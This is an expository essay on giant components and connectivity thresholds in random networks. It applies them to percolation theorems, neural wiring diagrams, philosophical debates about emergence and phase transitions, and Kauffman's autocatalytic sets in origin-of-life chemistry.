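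Mathematicians know more about graphs whose vertices all have the same degree d. It helps if the graph has expansion, meaning that every set of vertices has many edges leading out of it. The hypercube has this property. Its vertices are the strings of d zeros and ones, and each is linked to the d strings that differ from it in one place. With d = 20, there are about a million vertices with only 20 neighbours each, and a giant component still appears near p = 1/20, as Ajtai, Komlós and Szemerédi proved in 1982.

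Networks can also lose vertices instead of edges. *Supercritical Site Percolation on Regular Graphs* (Diskin, Krivelevich and Markbreit, 2026) gives expansion conditions under which such a network behaves as Erdős and Rényi found, with a single giant component and all others of order log n. Some condition on the whole graph is necessary in addition to good expansion of small sets, because two separate random graphs can satisfy the latter and would each have a giant component.

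### Graphs where every vertex looks the same

A graph is transitive if it looks the same from every vertex. Examples include grids and the infinite tree in which every vertex has three neighbours. Easo (2022) proved in *Existence of a percolation threshold on finite transitive graphs* that a sequence of finite connected transitive graphs of growing size has a threshold for a giant component unless it contains certain dense exceptions.

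On an infinite transitive graph, the counterpart of the giant component is an infinite component. Above the critical probability, some vertices still lie in finite components. In *Supercritical sharpness of percolation*, Diskin, Easo and colleagues (2026) determined how rare large finite components are. Let Φ(n) be the smallest number of edges leaving any finite set of at least n vertices. The probability that a given vertex lies in a finite component of n or more vertices is at most e^(−bΦ(n)), where b > 0 depends on the graph and p. The probability is also at least e^(−BΦ(n)) for some larger constant B, so the exponent is correct up to a constant factor.

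The reason is that a large component can stay finite only if every edge around it is absent. How many edges that takes depends on the geometry:

| Graph | Fewest edges around a million vertices |
|---|---|
| Square grid | 4,000 |
| Cubic grid | 60,000 |
| Tree with three neighbours per vertex | 1,000,002 |

In the random graph and on the tree, the chance of finding a second component of size k falls exponentially in k. On the square grid it falls exponentially only in √k, so large isolated components are less rare.

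The proof uses sprinkling, which means adding a few edges late. Before these edges are added, a large finite component may touch an infinite one in t or more places. Diskin and colleagues show that the probability of this, given the finite component, is at least, say, 0.995^t, as long as t is at most a fixed fraction of the smallest number of edges that can surround the component. If each place then has an independent 1 per cent chance of receiving a late edge, the probability that the component touches in at least t places and still stays separate is at most 0.99^t. Dividing the second bound by the first shows that the probability of a large finite component is at most (0.99/0.995)^t, or about 0.6 per cent for t = 1,000.

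The theorem limits the size of the finite components, not the share of vertices they contain. It therefore does not imply, as Quanta Magazine's *‘Stunning’ Percolation Proof Solves Decades-Old Puzzle About Phase Transitions* says, that fluid covers nearly the entire graph as soon as the probability is slightly above the threshold. On the tree with three neighbours per vertex, the critical probability is ½, and at p = 0.51 only about 11 per cent of the vertices lie in infinite components. There are also infinitely many such components at every p between ½ and 1, so the uniqueness of the giant component does not carry over either.

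The magazine's article ends with the question of whether a three-dimensional grid has an infinite component exactly at the critical probability, which the AI proof of 2026 has since settled. That proof depends on an inequality that holds for every finite graph, even if each edge has its own probability. The inequality concerns a vertex s, a set A of vertices and a target vertex t. If s is connected to at least one member of A, the chance that s is also connected to t is no lower than the chance that t is connected to the member of A least likely to reach it. This is less obvious than it sounds, because s might be connected to A mainly in cases where t is cut off.

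Blanc-Renaudie (2026), in *Notes on Kozma and Nitzan's proof of $\theta(p_c)=0$*, rewrote the argument for human readers and made it almost half as long. Gouéré (2026), in *On the proof of the Kozma-Nitzan conjecture*, did the same for a second proof, from OpenAI. All these theorems allow an irregular graph, but they require each edge to survive or fail independently of the others.

### Two complete wiring diagrams

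The roundworm *Caenorhabditis elegans* has 302 neurons. Lav Varshney and colleagues published a nearly complete map of their connections in 2011, covering the 279 neurons outside the throat that have synapses. Albert Lin, Runzhe Yang and colleagues analysed a map of the adult fruit fly's whole brain in 2024, counting two neurons as connected if at least five synapses lead from one to the other.

| | Roundworm, chemical synapses | Fruit fly brain |
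|---|---|---|
| Neurons | 279 | 127,978 |
| One-way connections | 2,194 | 2,613,129 |
| Outgoing connections per neuron | 7.9 | 20.4 |
| Largest strongly connected component | 237 neurons (85%) | 93% of neurons |
| The same in a random network | 99.9% | practically 100% |

Both animals average far more than one outgoing connection per neuron, the threshold at which a random network acquires a giant strong component. Their averages also exceed log n, which is 5.6 for the worm and 11.8 for the fly, the threshold at which a random network becomes strongly connected as a whole.

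Neither nervous system is strongly connected as a whole, and the random model overestimates the largest component in both. Part of the reason must be that some neurons only send or only receive signals within the network. A sensory neuron that receives no synapses cannot be reached from the rest, and a motor neuron that signals only to muscles cannot reach any other neuron. The worm's gap junctions, which are direct electrical contacts that work in both directions, also form a smaller largest component than the random model predicts. It contains 248 of the 279 neurons, whereas a random graph with the same 514 contacts would connect about 271.

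These shortfalls are small compared with the margin. In a random network with the fly's average number of connections per neuron, about 95 per cent of the connections would have to disappear before the giant strong component did. With the worm's average, the figure is about 87 per cent. The true figures could be higher because of hubs or lower because of clustering, and they can't be calculated from the averages alone. Human brains have even more links. A typical neuron in the cortex has thousands of synapses, far more than the natural logarithm of the brain's 86 billion neurons, which is about 25. The most numerous human neurons, the granule cells of the cerebellum, receive only about four inputs each, but that is still above the threshold of one.

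### Percolation in a dish

In *Percolation in living neural networks* (2006), Ilan Breskin, Jordi Soriano, Elisha Moses and Tsvi Tlusty brought a living network down to its threshold. They grew neurons from rat hippocampus in a dish, applied a brief voltage to the entire culture and recorded which of several hundred neurons fired. They then gradually weakened all the connections by adding increasing doses of CNQX, a drug that blocks the receptors at most excitatory synapses.

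Without the drug, a slight increase in voltage was enough to make nearly the whole culture fire together. Breskin and colleagues took the largest group that began firing in one such step as the giant component. As the dose rose, this group shrank until it vanished at a critical dose. Near that point its size followed a power law with an exponent of about 0.65, and the exponent stayed the same when they switched off the inhibitory synapses with a second drug. The exponent is 1 in the random graph and 5/36, or about 0.14, on a flat grid. They concluded from the shape of the curve that the number of connections per neuron follows a bell curve and has no heavy tail.

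In 2008 Soriano and colleagues, from the same laboratory, used the method to count connections. They reported that hippocampal neurons in culture have about 60 to 120 inputs on average and cortical neurons about 75 to 150, assuming that a neuron fires when about 15 of its inputs are active. They also tracked growing cultures and found that a culture became fully connected at about the age when the animal would have been born.

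A neuron needs more than one active input to fire, so the neurons that fire together are not a graph-theoretic component. The laboratory's later model, quorum percolation (2010), takes this into account. It resembles the 3-core, where each vertex needs several surviving neighbours and the transition is a jump. Suppose neurons have 90 random inputs on average and need 15 active ones to fire. If the voltage directly fires 7 per cent of the neurons, the activity spreads to about 8 per cent and stops. If it directly fires 8 per cent, the activity spreads to practically the whole culture.

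The jump in firing therefore occurs in a network whose wiring is far above its own threshold. CNQX doesn't cut any fibres, so the anatomical component is as large after the drug as before it, but one group of neurons loses the ability to set off the others. This loss may be less abrupt in reality, since Renault, Monceau and Bottani found in 2013 that the model's jump becomes a steep but finite slope if neurons gradually lose the charge they have received, as real ones do.

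### Which animals lie below the threshold

Every nervous system mapped so far is above the threshold for a giant component. In the worm, 85 per cent of the 279 mapped neurons already belong to one strongly connected component, so that share can rise by at most 15 percentage points. If the appearance of a giant component turned a collection of neurons into a mind, one would expect some animals to be below the threshold and others above it. People disagree about whether worms or flies have experiences, but both animals are above it.

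Pawel Burkhardt and colleagues reported in 2023 that neurons in the nerve net of one comb jelly species are fused together, with a continuous membrane instead of synapses between them. Few networks could be more thoroughly connected, yet comb jellies are among the animals least likely to have a rich mental life. Heart muscle cells are also linked by electrical contacts into a single network, which lets the heart beat as a unit. Rat neurons grown in a dish cross the connectivity threshold within weeks.

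A giant component may still be necessary for a mind. A brain whose neurons formed only small separate clusters could not combine information from the eyes and ears, or use either to control the limbs. But worms, comb jellies, hearts and cell cultures also have giant components, so having one cannot explain what distinguishes a person from them. Nor can it explain the difference between a person awake and the same person under anaesthesia, because the wiring is unchanged. Models of anaesthesia therefore count the links that are active at a given moment instead of the anatomical ones.

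## Whether the giant component is a case of emergence

Writers who compare the giant component with a mind usually call both emergent. The giant component is emergent in senses of the word so broad that almost every object has emergent properties, but not in a stricter sense that may apply only to conscious experience.

### Weak and strong emergence

*Emergent Properties* (O'Connor 2020) describes the general idea of emergence as dependence combined with autonomy. A tornado, for example, depends on the air and dust that compose it, but it can persist without any particular speck of dust, and people can understand tornadoes well without knowing particle physics.

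In *Downward Causation and the Autonomy of Weak Emergence*, Bedau calls a property nominally emergent if a whole can have it but its parts cannot. One example is the fluidity of water, which a single molecule cannot have. This definition is very broad and includes even properties that are easy to derive from facts about the parts, which Bedau calls "resultant". A circle, for example, has a shape that its individual points lack, but that shape follows immediately from the fact that all the points lie at the same distance from a centre.

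*Weak Emergence* (Bedau, 1997) calls a large-scale state weakly emergent if it can be derived from the rule governing the parts and the outside conditions, but only by simulation, working through the changes in the parts step by step. Bedau's main example is John Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that are either alive or dead. At each step, a living cell survives if it has two or three living neighbours, and a dead cell comes alive if it has exactly three. One starting pattern of five cells grows irregularly and settles down after 1,103 steps, which people discovered by running the game. A state is not weakly emergent if a shortcut exists, even one that nobody has found. If there is no shortcut, even a being that could calculate at enormous speed would have to go through all the steps.

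Chalmers (2002), in *Varieties of Emergence*, calls a phenomenon strongly emergent if the truths about it cannot be derived, even in principle, from the truths about the lower level. He sees one clear case, phenomenal consciousness. He thinks a colour-blind scientist with complete physical knowledge of the brain could not work out what it is like to see red. If so, physics needs additional basic laws that connect brain states with experiences. Bedau counts a whole as strongly emergent if it has causal powers that do not come from its parts, and he finds no role for such powers in current science. Wilson (2024), in *Precis of Metaphysical Emergence*, says that weak emergence differs from strong emergence in being compatible with the view that everything is physical.

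### Suddenness, surprise and complexity

None of these definitions depends on how quickly a property appears. A growing random graph very suddenly acquires the property of having at least 0.7n edges, but that property is only a count of edges.

An emergent property can also arrive gradually. Butterfield (2011), in *Less is Different*, takes emergence to be behaviour that is novel and robust compared with that of the parts or of smaller systems, and one of his examples is Henri Poincaré's roulette wheel. Suppose the ball's chance of stopping at a point rises linearly from zero at the start of the circle to a maximum at the end. If the first half is red and the second half black, red wins 25 per cent of the time. With ten red and ten black sectors in alternation, red wins 47.5 per cent of the time, and with a hundred of each, 49.75 per cent. With any smooth bias, red's chance approaches 50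 per cent as the wheel is divided more finely, but no number of sectors marks a threshold. The giant component itself can arrive gradually, as it does in networks with enormous hubs.

Surprise depends on the observer. Chalmers first describes weak emergence as whatever is unexpected given the lower-level principles, and he later calls emergence a psychological property. Erdős and Rényi found the double jump striking, but someone who has followed the derivation expects it, so if surprise were the test, the giant component would no longer be emergent for that person.

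Complexity alone doesn't make something emergent. Chalmers points out that a program in COBOL, an old business programming language, does complicated things with simple circuits and yet hardly seems emergent, because programmers put the complexity in. He prefers to reserve the word for cases where simple parts combine in simple ways to do something complex and interesting. A random graph has simple parts and a simple rule, but its giant component is just a large set of connected vertices and doesn't do anything complex.

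### Testing the giant component

A single vertex cannot have a giant component, so having one is a nominally emergent property of the graph. The same is true of the total number of edges, and Chalmers remarks that by this standard even file cabinets and decks of cards have many emergent properties.

Unlike the number of edges, the size of a random graph's giant component cannot be found by adding up counts from parts of the graph. A random graph with a million vertices and an average degree of two has about a million edges. If its vertices are divided at random into two halves, each half has about 250,000 edges, and about 500,000 run between the halves. The average degree within each half is only one, so the largest component there has a few thousand vertices, whereas the largest component of the whole graph has about 797,000. To calculate that size from the halves, one would have to know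 which of their components the edges between them connect.

The size of the giant component also depends little on which edges a random draw produces. Two independent draws of this graph share only about two edges on average, yet the sizes of their giant components usually differ by fewer than 2,000 vertices. The total number of edges is about equally stable, however, so robustness alone does not distinguish the two properties. The robustness also depends on placing the edges at random, because someone who chose their positions could fit a million edges among 1,415 vertices and leave all the others isolated.

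Connectivity is a property of the whole graph too, but in a random graph it nearly reduces to whether every vertex has an edge. It is also fragile, since a graph with a million vertices that has just become connected has about 14 edges, any one of which would disconnect it if removed. The giant component would usually lose only one vertex after such a removal.

The giant component is not strongly emergent. Given a list of edges, a search finds every component, and given only the average degree c, the equation S = 1 − e^(−cS) predicts the share S of vertices in the giant component. The giant component also has no causal powers of its own. A disease spreads through it one edge at a time, and the edges account for every infection. The product rule of explosive percolation explicitly uses component sizes to choose the next edge, but those sizes can be computed from the edges already present,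 so the whole only appears to act on its parts.

By Bedau's strict definition, the giant component's share of the vertices is not weakly emergent, because the equation gives that share without simulation. The definition depends only on whether such a shortcut exists, so the share was a resultant property even before anyone derived the equation.

The exact list of vertices in the giant component has a better claim to being emergent. No formula gives it, so one has to trace the edges of the particular graph. Bedau counts similar cases as weakly emergent, such as variants of the Game of Life whose typical behaviour is easy to predict but whose exact patterns are not. Still, tracing edges is only a mild form of simulation, since the order in which they arrived does not matter. Berenstain's *Strengthening Weak Emergence* adds the condition that the large-scale state must be compressible, meaning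 that a much shorter description captures it. The list of members fails this condition because random labels carry no pattern. For a million vertices at an average degree of two, specifying the members takes about 730,000 yes-or-no answers, compared with a million if each vertex is recorded separately. The component's size can be stated briefly, but a formula predicts it without any need to trace the edges.

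A broader sense of weak emergence covers any property of a whole that follows from the parts and their relations, whether or not there is a shortcut for deriving it. The giant component is weakly emergent in this sense. It also fits Butterfield's definition of emergence, because it is novel compared with single vertices and with graphs below the threshold, and robust from one random draw to the next.

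### Anderson's "More Is Different"

Philip Anderson's essay *More Is Different* (1972) is probably the best-known defence of emergence by a physicist, but people often cite it for stronger claims than it makes. Anderson accepted that the same fundamental laws govern all matter, including living bodies and minds. He rejected the "constructionist" hypothesis that someone who knew these laws could start from them and reconstruct the universe. He argued that large collections of particles behave in new ways, and that understanding them takes new concepts and research as fundamental as any in particle physics. He also denied that psychology is applied biology or that biology is applied chemistry.

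His evidence comes from broken symmetry. An ammonia molecule is a small pyramid that turns inside out tens of billions of times a second, so over time it has no preferred orientation, just as the laws of physics have none. A sugar molecule from a living organism also has a mirror image that the laws treat almost identically, but it is too large to switch between the two forms. Extrapolating from ammonia would therefore give the wrong prediction for sugar.

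Anderson's essay does not assert strong emergence, because he did not claim that large systems violate the fundamental laws or that a reasoner without limits could not derive their properties. He also did not claim that enough parts of any kind will produce something new. For example, a random graph with an average degree of 0.8 has no giant component however many vertices it has.

The constructionist programme succeeds for the random graph. Erdős and Rényi began with the rule for placing edges and derived the large-scale structure from it. The random graph supports Anderson's title, "More is different", only in the sense that the difference between the phases becomes clear in large graphs. Butterfield reports that the physicist Leo Kadanoff changed the slogan to "more is the same; infinitely more is different", because a phase transition in the strict sense requires an infinite system.

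### The dispute over infinite limits

A kettle of water contains finitely many molecules, and the equations for finitely many molecules produce only smooth curves. The philosopher Robert Batterman argued in 2005 that boiling is nevertheless a "real physical discontinuity" and that thermodynamics is right to represent it by a singularity. Menon and Callender, in *Turn and Face The Strange … Ch-Ch-Changes*, take this as the clearest statement of the view that the theory of finitely many molecules leaves out something real. If that view is right, the large-scale theory cannot be reduced to the small-scale one, meaning derived from it.

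Batterman (2009), in *Emergence, Singularities, and Symmetry Breaking*, makes the more modest claim that singularities are crucial to understanding some emergent features. Butterfield quotes him as conceding in 2010 that he had spoken "rather sloppily" of physical singularities and that it was better to speak of a qualitative change at a given scale.

Butterfield thinks the puzzle comes from asking only whether there is a discontinuity. He considers a function that stays at −1, climbs steadily between −1/N and 1/N, and then stays at +1. It is continuous for every finite N and jumps at zero only in the limit, but at N = 1,000 it already matches the limiting function everywhere except within a thousandth of zero. A magnet's response to a changing magnetic field steepens in the same way as the number of atoms grows. Butterfield concludes that physicists can deduce the strict discontinuity by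 taking the limit, and that a weaker version, the only one that is physically real, already occurs in finite systems.

Menon and Callender distinguish three ways reduction might fail. In the first, which they call conceptual novelty, the lower-level theory lacks a category that the higher-level theory uses. Molecular physics, for example, has no category for can openers, though every can opener obeys its laws. In the second, the lower-level theory can't explain why the higher-level description works. In the third, it leaves out something that exists, as believers in an immaterial soul think neuroscience does. They find conceptual novelty in phase transitions, at least on a strict reading, but little evidence of the other two failures, which are more serious.

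The random graph is a good test case because mathematicians can calculate its finite behaviour directly. The giant component shows conceptual novelty, because "giant" means a fixed share of the vertices as n grows and so does not strictly apply to any single graph. With three vertices and edge probability p, the largest component has 1 + 3p − p³ vertices on average, and this curve has no special feature at p = 1/2, where the average degree is one.

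In *Is More Different?*, Mainwood (2006) proposes saying that a finite system undergoes a phase transition if its free energy has a singularity in the infinite limit, and Butterfield endorses this usage. To exclude tiny systems, one can also require that the system be large enough, which is vague, as is the word "boil".

The branching-process argument starts from individual edges and explains why the formula for infinite graphs works for finite ones. Multiplying the number of possible neighbours by the edge probability c/n cancels n. With a million vertices and an average degree of 1.1, the giant component's size has a standard deviation of only about 4,000 around the predicted 176,000.

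The formula fails inside the critical window. At an average degree of 1.001, for example, it predicts about 2,000 vertices, but the largest component typically has several thousand. Butterfield describes a similar effect in physics, called finite-size cross-over. A material near its critical point behaves as if it were infinite only until the correlations between its atoms extend across the whole sample.

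The list of a random graph's edges describes the graph completely, so the random graph is a counterexample to the inference that reduction fails wherever there is a singular limit. Wayne makes the same objection in *Emergence and singular limits* (2012), using an oscillator whose large-scale behaviour can be fully explained at the base level despite a singular limit.

Batterman's better argument rests on universality, the fact that very different materials share the same critical exponents. Physicists explain it by repeatedly averaging over small blocks of a system and tracking how its description changes. Materials whose descriptions approach the same fixed point have the same exponents. But a fixed point requires a system that looks the same at every scale, and a finite system cannot look the same at scales beyond its own size. Menon and Callender explain that showing one large system resembles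 an infinite one does not answer this argument, because universality concerns whole classes of systems.

For random graphs, a short calculation explains at least part of the universality. Suppose each member of a family tree has k children, where k varies at random with mean m, and let b be the average of k(k − 1). When the probability S of surviving for ever is small, the condition for survival becomes

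S ≈ mS − (b/2)S², and therefore S ≈ 2(m − 1)/b.

The details of how k varies affect only b. For the random graph, b is 1 at the threshold, so the survival probability is about 2(c − 1). If each member has either three children or none, b is 2 and the survival probability is about m − 1. For any distribution with finite b, the survival probability grows in proportion to the distance from the threshold, so the exponent is 1. The calculation does not extend to real magnets. Neglecting fluctuations in a magnet gives an exponent of 0.5 for the magnetization, but Menon and Callender put the observed value at about 0.32.

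The random graph therefore cannot settle the dispute about kettles and magnets. Franklin (2026), in *Against Rigour*, finds Butterfield's account of finite systems convincing for a simple model of a magnet but thinks that boiling needs more work. He also thinks the debate has focused too much on whether a law connecting two theories may contain an infinite limit. Anyone who objects to the limit will also object to such a law. He thinks they would be persuaded by an explanation, based on the behaviour of the parts, of why details such as the exact number of particles stop mattering. The way n cancels in the random graph is a small example of such an explanation.

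### What an emergence explanation requires

The explanation of the giant component in a random graph includes a defined large-scale property (the largest component's share of the vertices), a rule for the parts (edges are independent), and a derivation of the property from the rule.

The claim that "organization" emerges from a network cannot be derived or checked until someone defines how an organized network differs from a disorganized one. The rule describing the parts must also not assume the result. A model does not explain why its parts act as a unit if one of its rules is that they do so once enough of them are connected.

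The derivation can be long or inelegant. Running the Game of Life derives the fate of a pattern, though Bedau admits that such derivations can contain too much detail for anyone to grasp. Observing a regularity does not count as deriving it. In one variant of the game, a chaotic mixture of living and dead cells spreads from almost every starting pattern, and Bedau says that people know this from watching many runs. The property is defined and the rule is exact, but people have connected them by observation rather than derivation.

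Someone who claims that a property is strongly emergent denies that it can be derived from the system's parts, and so needs a further law to connect the two, as Chalmers proposes for consciousness. The giant component isn't a precedent for such a law, because its connection to the edges follows from the rule that places them.

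## Self-sustaining chemistry as a threshold in a random network

Kauffman's theory of the origin of life is the most developed use of the random-graph analogy. It defines the emergent property exactly, gives a rule for the parts, and includes theorems that derive the property from the rule. But the theorems concern networks of chemical reactions, which differ from random graphs in ways that affect where the threshold lies and how abrupt it is.

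### Molecules that make one another's catalysts

A catalyst is a molecule that speeds up a reaction and comes out of it unchanged. Without catalysts, most reactions are too slow for their products to build up. In an autocatalytic set, the molecules catalyse one another's production. The formal version is called an RAF, short for "reflexively autocatalytic and food-generated". It is a set of reactions that meets two conditions:

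- Starting from a supply of simple molecules, the food set, the reactions can produce everything they consume.
- Every reaction has at least one catalyst that is either food or a product of the set.

For example, write molecules as strings of 0s and 1s, and let the food be the six strings with one or two digits. Two reactions can then form an RAF:

| Reaction | Catalyst |
|---|---|
| 01 + 1 → 011 | 100 |
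| 10 + 0 → 100 | 011 |

Neither reaction is an RAF alone, because each needs the other's product as its catalyst. Adding the reaction 011 + 100 → 011100, with 0000 as its only catalyst, gives a set that is not an RAF, because nothing in it produces 0000. Adding 101 + 1 → 1011 fails too, even if 011 catalyses it, because nothing produces 101. Smith, Steel and Hordijk (2013), in *Autocatalytic sets in a partitioned biochemical network*, use near misses like these to explain the definition. A fast algorithm finds the largest RAF in any network by repeatedly discarding reactions that fail a condition, until no remaining reaction fails one.

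The definition does not specify how the set starts. In the example, a little 011 or 100 must first form slowly, without a catalyst. Mossel and Steel (2004), in *Random Biochemical Networks*, also define a stricter kind of set, in which every catalyst must exist before the reaction that uses it. They suggest this may be too restrictive, since small amounts of a catalyst may be present by chance.

### Why longer molecules help

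Kauffman proposed autocatalytic sets in 1971. In 1986 he published theorems about them and, with Doyne Farmer and Norman Packard, a computer model. The molecules in their binary polymer model are all the strings up to length n that can be written with two letters. Any two strings can join end to end if the result is no longer than n, and any string can split at any point. Each molecule catalyses each reaction independently with the same probability p.

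A string of ten letters has nine bonds, so there are nine ways to form it by joining two shorter strings. Longer strings therefore have more reactions per kind of molecule. In the table, each join and its reverse split count as one reaction.

| Maximum length n | Kinds of molecule | Reactions | Reactions per kind of molecule | Reactions each molecule catalyses if p = 0.00001 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
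| 10 | 2,046 | 16,388 | 8 | 0.16 |
| 12 | 8,190 | 81,924 | 10 | 0.82 |
| 13 | 16,382 | 180,228 | 11 | 1.8 |
| 20 | 2,097,150 | 37,748,740 | 18 | 377 |

In *Molecular Diversity Required for the Formation of Autocatalytic Sets*, Hordijk, Steel and Kauffman (2019) simulated the model with p = 0.00001 and found that RAFs are very likely once n reaches 13. They cite data suggesting that real polymers catalyse reactions with about this probability or higher.

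Kauffman and Roli (2024) attribute the onset to the growing number of reactions per molecule. But that ratio rises by only three-eighths between n = 10 and n = 13, while the number of kinds of molecule rises eightfold. Most of the added catalysis comes from the assumption that each new kind of molecule is as likely as the old ones to catalyse any given reaction.

### How much catalysis a set needs

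The chemist Shneior Lifson objected to this assumption in 1997. If p stays fixed as the strings get longer, the number of reactions each molecule catalyses grows exponentially. At p = 0.00001 and a maximum length of 30, every molecule would catalyse about 600,000 reactions. A set is then bound to appear, but it is hard to believe that real molecules catalyse so many reactions.

Mossel and Steel proved that much less catalysis is enough. In the polymer model, the number of reactions each molecule catalyses has to grow only in proportion to n. If each reaction has λ catalysts on average, each molecule catalyses about λn reactions, and a given reaction has no catalyst with probability about e^(−λ).

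If λ is very small, an RAF is unlikely. There are 36 ways to join two of the six food molecules, counting order, and if none of these reactions has a catalyst, there is no RAF. The probability that none has a catalyst is e^(−36λ), so at λ = 0.001 the chance of an RAF is at most 3.5 per cent.

Now suppose that λ is large. A string of s + 1 letters can form from shorter strings in s ways, and none of these has a catalyst with probability e^(−λs). There are 2^(s+1) such strings, so the expected number that cannot form in this way is

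2^(s+1) · e^(−λs).

For λ = 4, summing this over all lengths of three or more letters gives 0.0028. The probability that catalysed reactions can build every string in the model is therefore at least 99.7 per cent. The catalysts are themselves strings, so they are then all available too. This bound holds for any n above 2, which addresses the biologist Eörs Szathmáry's concern that the theory needed enormous systems.

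At n = 13, the bound of λ = 4 means that each molecule catalyses about 44 reactions on average, whereas the simulated sets appeared at 1.8. Kauffman and Roli say the requirement is between one and two reactions per polymer, which they call chemically plausible. However, that figure cannot hold for all maximum string lengths. If each molecule catalysed two reactions on average and strings could have up to 1,000 letters, λ would be about 0.002 and the chance of an RAF would be at most 7 per cent.

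The stricter kind of set, which can form without any uncatalysed reactions, needs far more catalysis. At least one of the six food molecules must catalyse one of the 36 joins between food molecules. For a 50 per cent chance of this, each molecule would have to catalyse about 580 reactions at n = 13 and about 120,000 at n = 20. The figure of one or two reactions per molecule therefore depends on slow, uncatalysed reactions supplying the first catalysts.

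### More than a connected graph

Kauffman originally applied Erdős and Rényi's theorem directly. In his network, an arrow runs from each molecule to the product of every reaction it catalyses, and a giant component should appear when there is more than half an arrow per molecule. For p = 0.00001, this predicts a maximum length of 12, one letter shorter than in the simulations. Solé and De Domenico use the same criterion in their 2025 review and find its prediction consistent with simulation.

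Hordijk and colleagues call the agreement remarkable because the theorem does not apply. The arrows have a direction, and two molecules can have several arrows between them. The arrows are also not uniformly random, since more reactions lead to short molecules than to long ones. A giant component may not be reachable from the food, and an RAF can be smaller than a giant component. Hordijk and colleagues have no complete explanation for the agreement.

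The test is also weak, because one extra letter more than doubles the number of reactions, and a criterion that is wrong by a factor of two therefore usually predicts a length only one letter off. The threshold for a giant strong component, one outgoing arrow per vertex, would predict a length of 13, which matches the simulation exactly, but that match would not make it the right criterion, since a strong component may also lack a food supply.

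Treating chemistry as a graph causes a further problem. A reaction that needs two molecules cannot run on one, but a path in a graph needs only one link at a time. Marehalli Srinivas, Esposito and Freitas (2025), in *Hypergraph-based models of random chemical reaction networks*, illustrate this with three reversible reactions:

A ⇌ B, A + B ⇌ C + D, C ⇌ D.

If we start with only A, the first reaction produces B, and A and B can then make D. Without the first reaction, A cannot react because there is no B. Yet a graph that links each substance to its reactions still contains a path from A to D. A hypergraph avoids this misleading path because each of its edges can join several substances at once.

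Smith and colleagues point out that letting another molecule catalyse a reaction can never destroy an RAF, so having an RAF is a monotone property, as connectedness is for graphs. The general theorem about monotone properties therefore guarantees a threshold. They found that, in a broad class of networks, including some whose molecules are not polymers, the catalysis per molecule at the threshold is of the order of the number of reactions divided by the number of kinds of molecule. In the polymer model that ratio is about n, which agrees with Mossel and Steel's result.

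### Whether the onset is first-order

Kauffman and Roli call the appearance of the giant component a first-order phase transition and say that autocatalytic sets arise by "the same phase transition". The giant component grows continuously, so its transition is not first-order. There is some evidence that the chemical transition is first-order, but if it is, the two transitions are not the same.

At n = 13 and p = 0.00001, the largest RAF contains about 14,000 of the 16,000 kinds of molecule on average. Small RAFs are very unlikely at this p. The simplest would be a single reaction between food molecules, catalysed by a food molecule or by the reaction's own product, and the chance that a network contains one is only about 0.2 per cent. Hordijk and colleagues also cite a theorem that rules out small RAFs at the level of catalysis where RAFs first form. A network therefore usually has either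 no RAF or a very large one.

In this respect the largest RAF resembles the 3-core more than the giant component. The largest RAF and the 3-core are both what remains after repeated pruning. Each deletion can cause others, so pruning may remove everything from a network that is slightly too sparse.

However, the probability that an RAF exists rises gradually with λ, so the threshold is coarse, like the one for triangles. At any fixed λ, the probability that none of the joins between food molecules has a catalyst is e^(−36λ), however long the strings. The probability of an RAF therefore cannot tend to 1 unless λ grows without limit. The rise looks steeper in computer experiments, partly because each extra letter more than doubles the catalysis.

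Hanel, Kauffman and Thurner (2005), in *The phase transition in random catalytic sets*, used a related model to study how many products a random catalytic network eventually makes. With the density of production rules held fixed, they found an abrupt transition from a practically empty network to a fully populated one.

Marehalli Srinivas and colleagues built random networks whose reactions conserve atoms. In the simplest version, there is one kind of atom, and molecules differ only in how many atoms they contain. Each possible reaction, in which two molecules combine or one splits, is present with probability γ divided by the number of kinds of molecule. They asked how many kinds could form from an unlimited supply of one kind. The largest share stayed near zero until γ reached about 2.92 and then appeared to jump. Near that value, some networks had a large share and others almost none,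 with few in between, which is typical of a first-order transition. Some measurements did not scale as the standard theory predicts, probably because the simulated networks were small.

They obtained a different result when they held the supply of several substances constant and asked whether the network could convert them into one another. The transition to a network that could do so was discontinuous with one kind of atom but continuous with two. These networks have no catalysts, so the results do not establish the order of the RAF transition, but they show that a transition's order can depend on the chemistry and on the kind of connection.

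The size of the first sets also depends on the chemistry. In a model by Sanjay Jain and Sandeep Krishna, every molecule forms directly from food, so any closed loop of catalysis is an RAF. Hordijk and colleagues proved that, for p = 0.00001, a loop becomes more likely than not at between 39,000 and 69,000 kinds of molecule. In their simulations this happened at about 50,000 kinds, and the sets that appeared contained only about four molecules on average.

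### When a few catalysts do most of the work

Real molecules are not equally good catalysts. Kauffman and Roli say that it makes little difference whether the model distributes catalysis evenly or by a power law, in which a few molecules catalyse very many reactions. This is true in one respect, since *Autocatalytic Sets in Polymer Networks with Variable Catalysis Distributions* (2016) finds that the average catalysis needed still grows in proportion to n in such uneven cases.

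But an average can hide large differences between molecules. In *Can a self-sustaining chemical network emerge due to just a few catalysts?*, Kim and Sönmez (2026) give each molecule a random catalytic strength and let its effect vary from one reaction to another. If the strengths have a finite mean, the threshold is of the same order as before. If the mean is infinite, an RAF can be almost certain even when the overall intensity of catalysis tends to zero, and a single molecule may catalyse every reaction in the RAF.

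That requires molecules to differ extremely in strength. In one of their examples, the probability that a molecule's strength exceeds w is 1/√w. Among a million such molecules, the strongest would typically be about a trillion times as strong as the weakest. An RAF that depends on one exceptionally strong molecule is a poor example of order arising from many modest parts.

Kim and Sönmez also proved that Mossel and Steel's criterion can fail in both directions when molecules favour particular reactions. If every molecule catalyses thousands of reactions, but never a join between two food molecules, there is no RAF. If every molecule catalyses only one reaction, the join of 01 and 1, there is a tiny RAF. Predicting an RAF therefore requires knowing which reactions the molecules catalyse as well as how many.

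### From a closed network to a living one

An RAF is a list of possible reactions that doesn't specify how fast they run or what else happens in the mixture. Molecules in the set may also take part in reactions that use them up without replacing them, a difficulty Szathmáry called the "plague of side reactions". Mossel and Steel suggest that a molecule that helps to destroy an ingredient of a reaction be treated as an inhibitor of that reaction. Smith and colleagues proved that RAFs remain likely when inhibition is rare.

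A new inhibitor can destroy an RAF, so the property is no longer monotone and the general theorem no longer guarantees a threshold. Mossel and Steel also proved that deciding whether a network with inhibitors contains an RAF is NP-complete. No known algorithm can therefore do it efficiently in every case, though such sets need not be rare.

An RAF must also replace its molecules as fast as they drift away or react, or the set dies out. Smith and colleagues therefore define a kinetically viable RAF as one whose reactions make every molecule at least as fast as it disappears. Finding one is also NP-complete. The threshold theorems for ordinary RAFs do not imply that a viable one exists.

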